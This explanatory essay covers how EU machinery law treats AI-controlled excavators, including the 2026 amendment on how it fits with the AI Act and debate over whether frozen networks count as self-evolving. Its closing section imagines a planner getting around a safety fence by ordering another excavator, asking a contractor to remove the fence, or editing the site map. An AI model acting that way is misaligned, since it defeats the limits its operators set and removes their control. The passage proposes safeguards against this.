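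In July 2026 the European Union changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Both laws would have applied to machines containing high-risk AI. The amendment leaves these machines mainly to the Machinery Regulation, and most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply to them directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation's Annex III that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

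The amendment itself didn't change section 1.2.1, so the rule about task and movement space still applies. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, points out that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission adopts standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can show that they comply by following the standards made for the AI Act.

### Whether the law covers frozen networks

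The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Most excavators with learned controllers have frozen weights, so it is unclear whether the term applies to them.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks the term covers them. It reads the law as addressing behaviour that is hard to predict because a machine learned it, whether or not the learning has finished. Intertek sells help with compliance, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading.

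*Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), from the European standards body CEN, records a webinar exchange about which machines count as self-evolving. Someone suggested that only machines that go on learning during operation do. The reply was that predictability matters more than the name. If nobody can predict how a system will react, it should count as self-evolving, but this is relevant only where a safety function is concerned. The reply isn't an official interpretation. In practice, national market surveillance authorities will decide, and the EU Court of Justice will decide if they disagree.

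The law's wording gives some support to the narrower view. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that they can foresee, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. This suggests behaviour that changes after the sale, whereas a frozen network's rule stays the same. But the law's purpose favours the broader view, because fixing the weights of an unpredictable network doesn't make it any safer for a person standing beside the excavator it controls.

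Official guidance hasn't settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the chapter on AI in safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters of its guide on other subjects by November 2026, but the draft on AI still lacked full approval. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

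A manufacturer can avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping learned software out of the safety functions. Suppose a frozen network fills the bucket, while a few hundred lines of ordinary code enforce the fence and the stop button. On CEN's reading, the network raises no special issue because it performs no safety function. A network that detects people and stops the machine would perform one. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, but when such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system. The law therefore gives manufacturers a financial reason to divide the machine as Simplex does, using a simple part to keep it safe while a complicated part does the work.

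ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report from the international standards bodies, gives some technical guidance for using AI in a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, it sets out the risk factors and the methods available for controlling them.

A fleet that trains overnight is a clearer case, because its behaviour changes after the sale by design. It would probably count as self-evolving on either reading. The manufacturer would then have to foresee where the updates might lead, which is difficult if they depend on what the machines dug that day.

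### What these limits leave open

A fence, a safety filter and a stop button all restrict a machine's movement. They can't make an excavator dig well, and sometimes the harm comes from what it fails to do. If it stops at the correct boundary with a trench wall half cut, it may leave a slope that collapses on someone walking past.

External limits also don't change what a planner is trying to achieve. A small digging policy can act on the world only through the arm and tracks, so a limit on their movement covers nearly everything it can do. A planner with network access can also act without moving the machine, so it could get around a limit while the bucket still obeyed the safety filter. If the fence prevents it from finishing the last three metres of a drainage trench, it might order a second excavator, ask a contractor to take the fence down, or edit the site map that supplies the filter's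 coordinates.

European law may not cover actions such as ordering an excavator. The order could count as going beyond the machine's "defined task", but the requirements of Annex III apply only where the corresponding hazard to health and safety exists, and the harm from an unwanted purchase is financial.

Engineers can deal with some of this by applying the idea of an operating area to software. They can store the boundary on a separate computer, where the planner can read it but not change it, give the planner a short list of permitted tools, and cap what it can spend. Like the fence, these restrictions hold whatever the planner has learned, provided that no permitted tool can be used to get around them. That condition is harder to check than a fence, because an engineer can measure how far an arm reaches, but the effects of a tool that sends messages depend on what the people who read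 them are willing to do.

A planner's request to move the boundary may also be justified. If the survey put the boundary three metres short of the drain, the manager needs to know, and a planner that couldn't send messages would leave the trench unfinished without explanation. A reasonable arrangement lets the planner request a change but requires a person to walk to the edge of the site, check what is on the other side, and move the boundary with a key the planner doesn't have.
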